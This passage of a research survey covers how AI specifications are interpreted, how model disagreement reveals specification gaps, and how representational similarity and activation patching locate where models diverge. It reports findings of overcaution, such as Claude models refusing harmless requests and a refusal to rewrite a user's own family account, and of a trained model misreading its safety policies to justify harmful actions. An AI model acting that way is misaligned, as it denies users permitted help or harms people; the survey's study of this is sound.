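Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method for training a model on a constitution. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its original form. A model answers potentially harmful requests, a copy of it criticizes each answer against a principle drawn at random from the constitution, and the model revises the answer. After several rounds with new principles, the developer fine-tunes a model on the revised answers. This model then writes pairs of answers, a judge model picks the one in each pair that better fits a random principle, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the preferred ones more likely.

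The critic and the judge both have to interpret the principles. Told to minimize harm, a model might count only physical harm in one case and include hurt feelings in another. Contradictions between principles also make the training signal inconsistent. When a request is useful but risky, a helpfulness principle favors one answer and a safety principle favors another. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a constitution that merely lists both leaves their relative weight to training, where even the designers can't see it. He et al. suggest that different base models could then turn out quite differently under the same constitution.

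OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a *chain of command* for resolving some conflicts. Every principle and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. For example, if a user asks the model to roast them, it should generally do so, because the request outranks the default against abusive language. But the ranking can't resolve conflicts between principles at the same level or determine what a vague word means.

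A controlled experiment shows that two specifications can agree on every training example and still produce models that disagree elsewhere. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two specifications with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One justified them by affordability and the other by a preference for American things. They trained a separate copy of a Llama base model on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability specification preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transportation, and the other copy took more pro-American political positions. The experiment does not test whether a single ambiguous specification can make models disagree.

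### Scenarios that force a choice between values

In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues looked for gaps in specifications by searching for requests on which models disagree. They started from 3,307 values that earlier Anthropic research had found in Claude's conversations, and generated over 300,000 requests that each set two values against each other. One was about whether an internet company should charge low-income rural communities less than wealthy cities, which pits social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 emphasized profitability.

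Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. A judge model scored each answer on both values, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favors it). The disagreement on a request is the larger of two standard deviations:

disagreement = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

Suppose five models score 0, 0, 3, 6 and 6 on social equity. The mean is 3 and the squared deviations are 9, 9, 0, 9 and 9, which average 7.2, so the standard deviation is √7.2, or about 2.7. Disagreement is the larger of the two values' standard deviations, so it is about 2.7 if the scores on business effectiveness vary less. Zhang and colleagues' threshold for substantial divergence is 1.5, the standard deviation when half the models score 2 and half score 5. The maximum possible disagreement is 3.

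Models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios, almost a quarter of the total. The scenarios were meant to provoke disagreement, so this figure is weak evidence of how often models disagree on ordinary requests.

### What different developers' models favor

Zhang and colleagues also counted the values the models expressed in the high-disagreement scenarios. Claude models more often showed ethical responsibility and intellectual integrity, OpenAI models favored efficiency, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok showed more emotional depth. For other values, including business effectiveness, models differed widely but not by developer.

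Claude models declined problematic requests up to seven times as often as other models. They usually explained why and offered other help, while OpenAI's o3 had the highest rate of flat refusals. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet most often responded differently from nearly all the other models. Grok 4 complied with requests that other models refused as harmful, such as one for a dark comedy routine about suicide, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests.

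These patterns may reflect the companies' specifications, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they may also come from pretraining data or other parts of training. The list of values came from Claude's conversations, and the judges were mostly Claude models, which could skew the comparison.

Measured priorities also depend on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare pairs of values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models chose one of these options in at least 48% of comparisons, and some always did. Forcing a choice would have made these answers look like priorities. This is less of a problem for Zhang and colleagues, who let models answer freely, but counting expressed values still doesn't distinguish a firm priority from a slight leaning.

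### From disagreement to a flaw in the text

Models from two companies can disagree even if both companies' specifications are clear, because the specifications differ. Disagreement among models trained on the same specification is better evidence of a gap in that specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore analyzed five OpenAI models separately and had three judge models check their responses against OpenAI's Model Spec.

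All five models' responses failed the check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most. The share rose with the level of disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues summarize the increase as 5- to 13-fold. They reason that a specification may be difficult or impossible to satisfy if five quite different answers all violate it.

The trend supports a link, but less strongly than the ratio suggests. In about 95% of the most disputed scenarios, at least one response passed, so an acceptable answer existed. A modest rise in the failure rate can also produce the ratio. If five responses fail independently with equal probability, raising that probability from 41% to 55% increases the share of scenarios where all five fail from about 1% to 5%. Real failures aren't independent, but the disputed scenarios may just have been somewhat harder to answer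 or judge.

The individual cases show more clearly what can go wrong:

| Disagreement | Compliance check | Example | Possible flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | All fail | A request for risky information that might serve legitimate research | The principle "assume best intentions" conflicts with safety rules |
| High | All pass | A request for help building self-defense tools, where every model refuses to explain homemade firearms but only some suggest alternatives | Too little detail to tell a good answer from a poor one |
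| Low | All fail | A request for an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which every model refuses | A commitment to facts conflicts with the principle that no topic is off limits |

The vaccine case shows that models can agree where the specification conflicts with itself. The case might also be unrelated to any flaw in the specification, since all five models could have learned to refuse a request that it allows.

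Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, criticize the use of disagreement as a signal because it misses flaws that all models resolve the same way and can appear where the text has no flaw. They point out that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model. OpenAI says that training can also lag behind revisions to the spec, accidentally teach the wrong behavior, or fail to carry over to new situations.

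Such failures are common enough to matter. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts, each with a short note on what compliance means for that prompt. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts and o3 on 80%. So on at least 8% of prompts, and possibly as many as 48%, one model complied and the other did not, even though human reviewers had checked what the right behavior was. Some of these failures may have occurred because the specification was revised after the older models were trained.

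Using a different test, *SpecEval* (2025) found similar rates of 79% for GPT-4.1 on OpenAI's specification and 84% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on Anthropic's. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan calls for developers to report such figures themselves. These figures would help outsiders judge how much disagreement could come from models that don't follow a clear rule.

### Judges that read the same text differently

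The compliance check is itself uncertain because Zhang and colleagues' three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed only moderately. Their Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two judges, was 0.42. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of responses as problematic, while the other two each flagged about 36%.

In one case, a user asked a model to rewrite a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust in modern slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini rated the refusal as compliant because the specification allows a model to push back like a conscientious employee. Claude rated it as a violation because the user had only asked for a change to their own material. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of these disagreements come from different readings of the specification rather than from mistakes.

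The choice of judge can change the results considerably. In *BMMS* (2026), GPT-4o was judged to violate hard constraints in its own specification on 9, 14 or 17 of 40 test prompts, depending on which of three models graded it. Zhang and colleagues' comparison between random and disputed scenarios is more reliable than either percentage alone, because a judge that is too strict is too strict on both. But the comparison would still mislead if judges make more errors on disputed scenarios, which seems likely.

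### Changing the text and keeping the models

Another way to test for ambiguity is to have models interpret a rule instead of acting on it, so that the result doesn't depend on how well each model learned to follow the rule. He and colleagues asked five open-weight models whether responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution. For 20 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in more than 85%. Some of this disagreement probably arises because such rules hardly apply to everyday requests. For the five most disputed rules, telling the models how to interpret them, for instance narrowly or broadly, generally reduced disagreement.

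*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) provides clearer evidence that vague text causes disagreement, because the study changed the text while keeping the models and conversations the same. Six models labeled chatbot conversations for harassment, hate speech and nonviolent crime, once with a paragraph-length definition and once with a detailed document, which for harassment had over 300 lines. With the detailed document, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini disagreed about whether someone intended harassment fell from 22.9 to 0.4 per 1,000 conversations, a 57-fold reduction and the largest in the study.

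Even with the detailed text, three leading models disagreed 191 times. In most of the cases that Berlin and Swanda audited, each model cited a different provision of the same document. Berlin and Swanda caution that not every disagreement reveals a gap in the document, since some depend on how readily a model treats the user as suspicious from the start.

More agreement also doesn't guarantee better answers. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models which requirements an automatic checker could decide, and found that more detailed instructions could make the models agree more but answer less accurately. Replacing the eight worked examples with eight equally correct ones raised accuracy from 58% to 76%.

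In these experiments, models could read the specification when they answered. A trained model usually has to rely on what it learned, so the effect of clearer wording may be smaller. To measure it, someone would have to train several models on a vague specification and several on a clarified one, then compare the disagreement within each group. Li, Wichers and colleagues did part of this when they trained Qwen models on three versions of a specification with the same five rules. With the bare rules, one model misinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed subrules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. This shows that wording can affect how a trained model applies a rule, but they measured misbehavior rather than disagreement between models.

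### Contradictions found by reading, and revisions since

Xie and colleagues split the Model Spec into 405 rules and had a language model look for situations in which two rules at the same authority level could not both be satisfied. It reported 13 candidates, five of which the researchers confirmed by hand. In one, a user asks a model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only code. One rule requires the model to change nothing but the comments, while another requires the code to run.

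The same contradiction can arise in many scenarios, so the five found could be involved in many of the 70,000 disputed ones. The search did not cover vague wording, and it covered only OpenAI's specification, while the disputed scenarios include disagreements between different companies' models.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the Model Spec on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and August 18, 2026, all after the April 2025 version that Zhang and colleagues tested. The September update separated two authority levels that had previously ranked equally, which settles conflicts between them. It also changed how models should refuse, to make answers near safety boundaries more helpful. This change is relevant to cases like the self-defense request, but it came six weeks before Zhang and colleagues published their results. The August 2026 update clarified how to handle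 false premises in a user's question. When Xie and colleagues reported their five contradictions, the Model Spec's developers responded positively and began internal discussions.

Rerunning Zhang and colleagues' scenarios on current OpenAI models would show whether disagreement has fallen, but not whether the revisions caused any drop, because the models have changed too.

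## Do models that disagree represent the input differently?

When two models disagree, a researcher who has their weights can compare their activations on the same input. Similar activations would suggest that the disagreement arises late, when the models turn what they have computed into an answer, while different activations would suggest that it starts earlier. Both inferences are weak, partly because of how the comparison works.

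### Why the numbers don't line up

Suppose one layer of a model computes the activations 2 and 5, and the next layer multiplies them by the weights 1 and 3 and adds the results to get 17. If we swap the two activations and also swap the two weights, the sum is still 17, and the swap doesn't change the sum for any other input either. An activation's position in the layer therefore means nothing by itself, and two training runs can put the same information in different positions. They can also spread it over several activations in different proportions, as long as the next layer's weights compensate. Two models often have different numbers of activations per layer, so matching their activations one to one may not be possible.

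A measure of representational similarity therefore has to disregard some differences. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual candidates, which range from reordering or rotating the activations to any reversible linear transformation. One can argue for disregarding all of these, since the next layer could reverse them. But almost any two models would then count as identical if the layer had more activations than there were inputs, such as 4,000 activations and 200 questions.

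### The main measures

To use any of these measures, a researcher runs the same inputs through both models, picks a layer in each, and records the activations in a table with one row per input.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) calculates how similar model A's representations of each pair of inputs are, does the same for model B, and correlates the two sets of similarities. It doesn't require matching individual activations in A to activations in B. The similarities could show whether both models place the car wash question closer to a question about a gas station than to one about walking to a bakery.

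Other measures test how well one model's activations can be converted into the other's. Linear regression predicts each activation in B from all of those in A. *Orthogonal Procrustes* allows only rotations and reflections, and measures the distance that remains after the closest fit.

*Nearest-neighbor overlap* is the share of an input's k nearest neighbors that two models have in common. In each model, these neighbors are the k other inputs whose activations are most similar to that input's. If each model has a list of ten neighbors and three inputs appear on both lists, the overlap for that input is 0.3.

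*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is among the most widely used measures. Its linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where X and Y are the two models' tables of activations, after subtracting each column's average, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large if activations in one model rise and fall together with activations in the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. The same number comes out if one takes the dot product of every two inputs within each model and then the cosine between the two resulting tables. CKA is thus also a comparison of pairwise similarities.

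CKA stays the same after reordering, rotating or reflecting a model's activations, multiplying them all by the same number, or adding the same vector to the activations for every input. It changes after stretching one direction more than another. Suppose models A and B each have two activations per input, and four inputs lie at the corners of a square in model A. If B's activations are the same except that one of the two is three times as large, CKA is 0.78, although linear regression would predict B's activations from A's perfectly.

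### Identical activations, opposite answers

Suppose models A and B compute the same last-layer activations h for every question, and each chooses between "Walk" and "Drive" by the sign of a weighted sum of h. If B's weights are A's weights times −1, the models disagree on every question, even though the CKA between their last-layer activations is 1, the maximum.

A model C with activations −h and the same weights as B always agrees with A, because the two minus signs cancel. The CKA between A and C is also 1. Complete agreement and complete disagreement get the same score because CKA doesn't include the weights that turn the activations into an answer.

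Two trained models are unlikely to have exactly reversed weights, but CKA can also miss their disagreement in a more realistic case. CKA depends mainly on the directions in which the activations vary most, while the answer may depend on a direction in which they vary little. If 99% of the variance reflects the topic of the question and 1% determines the answer, two models that match exactly on the topic but are unrelated in the direction that determines the answer have a CKA of 99²/(99² + 1²) = 0.9999. If each model answers "Walk" half the time, they still disagree on about half of the questions.

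Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) showed in *Not all solutions are created equal* that activations and outputs can change independently in networks simple enough to analyze completely. Their networks multiply an input x by two weight matrices in turn, so the activations are W₁x and the output is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the activations but leaves every output the same. Changing only W₂ changes the outputs but not the activations.

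Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that give such a network the lowest possible training error. They used it to choose weights that made the activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. They also rearranged the activations of a nonlinear network that recognizes handwritten digits, so that its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted digit for any training image.

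Ordinary training would not produce an elephant, so these examples show what is possible rather than typical. Braun and colleagues also looked for pressures that would tie activations to the task. In the linear networks, neither good performance on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs did so. Robustness to small random changes in the weights did, because it requires solutions in which the training data fully determine how similarly the network represents any two inputs. Training methods that favor small weights may have a similar effect.

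In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) proved a related result for a linear autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input from its activations. Under idealized training, two runs on the same data with different initial weights almost surely end with a CKA below 1, even if both reach the lowest possible error. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, makes the best solutions match. However, several of the paper's predictions failed on trained networks that didn't meet its proofs' assumptions.

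### How well the measures track behavior

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tested how closely representational similarity follows behavior in trained models. The benchmark applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). For the comparison with behavior, the researchers trained groups of ten models that differed only in their random seed, giving 45 pairs per group. For each pair, they measured the similarity of the last hidden layers, the share of inputs with different predicted labels, and the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities.

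The table gives rank correlations with the divergence for one model and dataset of each type. A value of 1 would mean that pairs with more similar activations always had more similar outputs.

| Measure | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| RSA | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
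| Nearest-neighbor overlap (Jaccard) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Most of these correlations are positive but modest. For BERT, which labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, CKA's correlation of 0.48 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. The last hidden layer feeds directly into the classifier, so one would expect a closer link there than in earlier layers. But models that differ only in their seed are probably quite alike, and the correlation could be higher in a more varied group. CKA's correlation with differences in overall accuracy was −0.06 for BERT.

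In a test closer to the question of why models disagree, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues trained groups of models on data with artificial clues to the right label. The clues were always correct for some groups and less reliable for others. The researchers then checked whether activations were more similar within groups than between them. CKA separated the ResNet18 groups perfectly, scoring 1.00, but scored only 0.38 on the BERT groups. The best measures for BERT, all based on nearest neighbors, reached 0.64. So CKA did not always reveal that models had learned to rely on different features.

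No measure did well everywhere. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

These measures compare one layer at a time. In *From Layers to Networks*, Khandait and Gerken (2026) combined several layers by turning each layer's table of similarities into probabilities of stepping from one input to another, then multiplying the resulting tables. This is meant to preserve what the layers have in common. On SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, one version of the method had a correlation of 0.74 with differences in output, compared with 0.52 for CKA. On BERT, its correlation was 0.38, lower than CKA's. The best choice of layers also depended on the test, so some of the gain on SmolLM2 may come from choosing layers that happened to suit these 45 pairs.

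### Language models from different developers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models that differ in more than their seed. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, and repeated part of the analysis with two larger ones. In the middle layers, two models' activations were slightly more alike on problems where their answers differed (average CKA 0.951) than on problems where they gave the same answer (0.906).

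The two averages come from different sets of problems, and CKA depends on which inputs are in the set and how many there are, so these results don't establish that similar activations cause disagreement. Usama and Chang also found higher CKA on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on those that most models solved (0.830), and models disagree more often when some of them are wrong. In mathematics the pattern was reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Still, CKA was not clearly lower where the answers differed, as it should have been if different answers usually came from different activations in the middle layers.

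Usama and Chang locate the difference later in the computation. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They split each model at the layer where the probe first did better than chance. Average CKA was 0.875 before the split and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models agree on how to encode the input but disagree on how to produce the output. But they also report an average of 0.917 for deep layers, so the size of the drop must depend heavily on how one groups the layers.

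The most useful control was a set of untrained models with random weights, which had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 after training. A CKA of 0.86 between two trained models might therefore be weak evidence of what they learned.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim about representational similarity is that it increases as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different data, even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The paper compares images and text to the shadows in Plato's cave. Both are projections of the same world, so models that learn enough from either should represent it similarly.

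The evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes mostly from measuring how much an input's nearest neighbors in one model overlap with its nearest neighbors in another. Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. The paper also compared image models' representations of Wikipedia images with language models' representations of the matching captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more a caption's neighbors in that model matched the corresponding image's neighbors in an image model.

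Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and neural networks tend toward simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealized case, in which a model learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together. With enough data, its representation f satisfies

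f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. If every event in the world has exactly one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for images as for captions, so both models learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave out much of what an image shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't cover this. They also note that the overlap between language and image models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. A score of 0.16 means that the models share, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbors, but with about 1,000 inputs, chance would give only 0.01.

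### Which inputs and which measure

Similarity also depends on the inputs a researcher chooses. Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, computed CKA for pairs drawn from 64 image models on 23 datasets, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The consistency of these rankings depended mainly on the training objective. It was highest among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and lower among models trained to classify images or match them with text. Architecture and model size did not seem to matter much.

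Ciernik and colleagues also found that CKA correlated strongly with differences in the models' task performance on single-domain datasets. The correlation varied widely on datasets that mix domains and was consistently low on specialized datasets, including medical images. So a similarity score computed on general images may not apply to the medical scans on which two models disagree.

In 2026, several papers questioned the evidence for convergence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA rises with model size even when the representations are unrelated. For unrelated random activations, its chance level grows roughly in proportion to the number of activations divided by the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favors deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from.

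To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recomputed the highest score. They set the zero point at a level that shuffled data exceed only about 5% of the time. Before this correction, CKA between language and image models had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. The correction reduced that correlation to 0.45, which is still a trend but a much weaker one, while the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

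Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The zero point tends to follow the layer with the highest chance level, which may not be the layer where the models are most alike. For one family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. With the original study's preprocessing and layers fixed in advance, the trend kept its direction, so they consider it an open question whether the overall geometry converges.

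They make a similar point about *Back into Plato's Cave*, a 2026 paper by Koepke and colleagues, which found that nearest-neighbor overlap falls sharply on much larger sets of inputs. An input's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it among a million inputs than among a thousand, so the comparison becomes finer. The overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of inputs.

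*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the measures in this debate differ in what they compare as well as in scale. Neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are closest, while CKA also depends on how far apart they are. Shi and colleagues prove that, in an idealized setting, two models trained with different objectives rank all distances in the same order, but their CKA stays below 1 however much data they get. A low CKA can therefore come from differences in the size of distances that don't affect which inputs a model treats as most alike.

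Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from it. Explaining a disagreement doesn't require settling either question, because even models with fully converged representations could give opposite answers, as A and B do. More accurate models do tend to share more errors, but that finding is about their outputs rather than their representations.

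### What a score says about one disagreement

CKA is undefined for a single input, because subtracting the average leaves only zeros. It is always 1 for two inputs, as long as each model distinguishes them. To apply it to the car wash question, a researcher would need a set of inputs, such as several hundred questions about errands, and the score would measure how similarly the two models arrange that whole set.

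A high score means that both models represent the main differences among these questions similarly at the chosen layers. The disagreement could still come from a low-variance direction, a later layer or the final weights. Without a comparison to untrained models or shuffled inputs, a high score may not even mean that the models learned something similar.

A low score shows that the two arrangements differ, but not that the difference affects the answer, since models with identical outputs can also score low. One check is to compare models that agree. If GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored no lower with each other than each did with a model that gives the same answers as it, the low score would not help explain why they disagree about the car wash.

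Nearest neighbors are more useful for a single question because a researcher can read them. For example, the smaller model might place the car wash question near questions about short walks, while the larger one places it near questions about car maintenance. That would suggest a specific explanation, which the researcher could test by changing the activations. Replacing one model's activations with the other's is simplest when both models come from the same base model. Otherwise, the researcher first needs a way to translate between their activations, such as the learned map used in model stitching.

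## Where in the computation do two related models part?

A post-trained model has the same architecture as its base model and starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations usually correspond. Researchers can swap activations between them to test which differences in the computation change the answer, which a similarity score such as CKA can't show.

Researchers use three tools to find where two related models diverge. *Probes* test whether a model's activations contain the information needed for the answer. *Model stitching* joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other to locate a difference by layer. *Cross-model activation patching* replaces one model's activations with the other's at a chosen layer and prompt positions, so it locates a difference by both layer and position.

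### How activation patching works

Ordinary activation patching involves one model and two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. The researcher saves the activations from the first prompt, then runs the second prompt with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that component matters for the answer.

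The cross-model version keeps the prompt fixed and changes the model. Suppose a base model answers "Walk" to the car wash question and its fine-tuned version answers "Drive". The steps are:

1. Run the fine-tuned model, the *donor*, on the question and save its activations.
2. Run the base model, the *recipient*, on the same question and record its score s, the log-probability of "Walk" minus that of "Drive".
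3. Run the base model again, but after one layer, overwrite its activations at some positions with the donor's. The remaining layers continue with the base model's weights.
4. Record the new score and compute how much of the gap the patch closed.
5. Repeat this for other layers and positions, and with the two models' roles reversed.

The recovery score for step 4 is

R = (s(patched) − s(recipient)) / (s(donor) − s(recipient))

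If the base model scores 1, the fine-tuned model −3 and the patched model −2, then R = −3/−4 = 0.75. R is 0 when the patch changes nothing and 1 when it closes the whole gap. R can fall outside this range, and it is unreliable when the base and fine-tuned models' scores barely differ, because the denominator is then close to zero.

Patching activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model tests whether they are enough to produce a behavior, while patching in the other direction tests whether the fine-tuned model needs its own activations to show that behavior (Loos and Eberle, 2026, *KV-Cache Patching*).

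A patch can also change the answer by breaking the model. *Test, then Route* (2026), which uses the same formula for patches between two prompts, therefore counts a changed answer only if the two candidate answers together have a probability of at least 30%. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for damage from mixing models by comparing the effect of moving activations from the same arithmetic problem between two models with the effect of moving activations from a different problem.

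### Early evidence that fine-tuning keeps existing mechanisms

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. Each prompt listed which object was in which box, and the model had to name what one of the boxes contained. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, and two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although they had not been trained on the box task.

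The researchers first looked for the attention heads responsible, the units in an attention module that move information between positions. In Llama-7B, 72 heads were enough to reach the model's full accuracy. When the researchers disabled all but these 72 heads in the arithmetic models, those models were still 72% to 73% accurate, better than the whole of Llama-7B. When they patched groups of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B, the heads that retrieve the name of the object were enough on their own to raise its accuracy to the fine-tuned level.

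Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning enhances an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. But fine-tuning did add to that mechanism, since a separate search in the arithmetic models found 175 heads, including all or nearly all of the original ones. The study covered only one task and one base model.

### What models represent and what they answer

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, combined all three tools to study disagreements between base models and their post-trained versions. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights, and the post-trained version of each, classified German texts as written by a human or an AI. The human texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles, and textbook summaries. Language models wrote counterparts to each kind.

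For each text, Laubrock recorded the log-probability of the answer "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human). The measure of how well this score separates the two kinds of text is *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a random AI text scores higher than a random human text, and z converts this probability into standard deviations on a bell curve. d′ is 0 if AI texts score higher in half of all pairs, 1 if they score higher in 76%, and −1 if they score higher in 24%.

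Sensitivity (d′) doesn't depend on the threshold a model uses to choose between the two answers. A model that answers "human" every time can still have a high d′ if it is less confident in that answer for AI texts. This mattered because in 23 of 36 conditions a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The d′ values therefore describe how the models' preferences rank the texts, not how many answers are right.

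To find out whether the models had the information at all, Laubrock trained probes on the activations at the last position of the prompt and tested them on new texts. The table compares the median probe with the average d′ of the six models' answers.

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
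| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the texts well, but the models' answers were close to chance or below it. A bias toward one answer can't explain a negative d′, because a bias shifts the scores of all texts equally. The models must have treated some typical features of human writing as signs of AI, or the reverse.

Post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Starting from chance, a drop of this size would mean that AI texts score higher in 41% of pairs instead of 50%. The average drop was similar, at 0.29, when Laubrock included two other versions of the prompt. But d′ fell with all three versions in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and text type, so the average doesn't predict what happens in a particular model.

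The probes may have succeeded by picking up only vocabulary and style, since a classifier that used only word frequencies did at least as well, with a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages. More generally, a probe shows that a classifier trained by the researcher can find the information, but the model itself may not use it.

Training a probe on one model and testing it on the other gives a first hint about where the two differ. Laubrock trained probes on a base model's activations for the text itself, and they worked almost as well on the post-trained version. Probes trained at the last position, where the answer forms, lost between 0.7 and 1.9 in d′ on average in the upper layers. Post-training thus seems to have changed the activations for the text only a little, although many of those probes scored so close to the maximum that a moderate change would not have shown.

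### Locating the change by layer

Laubrock used stitching to test which differences affect the answer. Two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, have public checkpoints from each training stage, and their d′ on the textbook summaries fell during supervised fine-tuning. For each of these 32-layer models, Laubrock built hybrids from the base and fine-tuned checkpoints, passing activations unchanged between the two parts.

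| | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (first 8) | −0.01 (first 16) |
| Lower layers fine-tuned, rest from base | −0.50 (first 8) | −0.48 (first 6) |

The hybrids behaved more like the model that supplied their lower layers. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model turns a finished judgment into words, the upper layers would have determined the result.

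However, some hybrids fell outside the range of the two models they came from. With its first 8 layers fine-tuned, Apertus did worse than the fine-tuned model, and with only the first layer fine-tuned it reached 0.73, better than either original. Splicing itself can apparently affect the results. As a control, Laubrock tested the same kind of hybrid on factual statements. Both originals judged these about equally well, and the hybrids performed similarly, which shows that splicing doesn't damage the models in general. But the textbook judgments were much closer to chance than the factual ones, and near chance a small disturbance can reorder the texts. On the chat messages, using the base model's lower layers largely removed the effect of fine-tuning, but using the first 8 fine-tuned layers did not produce it. The evidence for the lower layers is therefore suggestive, and stronger for OLMo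 2 than for Apertus.

### Locating the change by position

Stitching two models at a layer has the same effect as patching all positions there at once. Laubrock next patched the positions separately, at 12 layers, to see whether the change was in the text, in the instruction before it, or in the question and answer cue after it.

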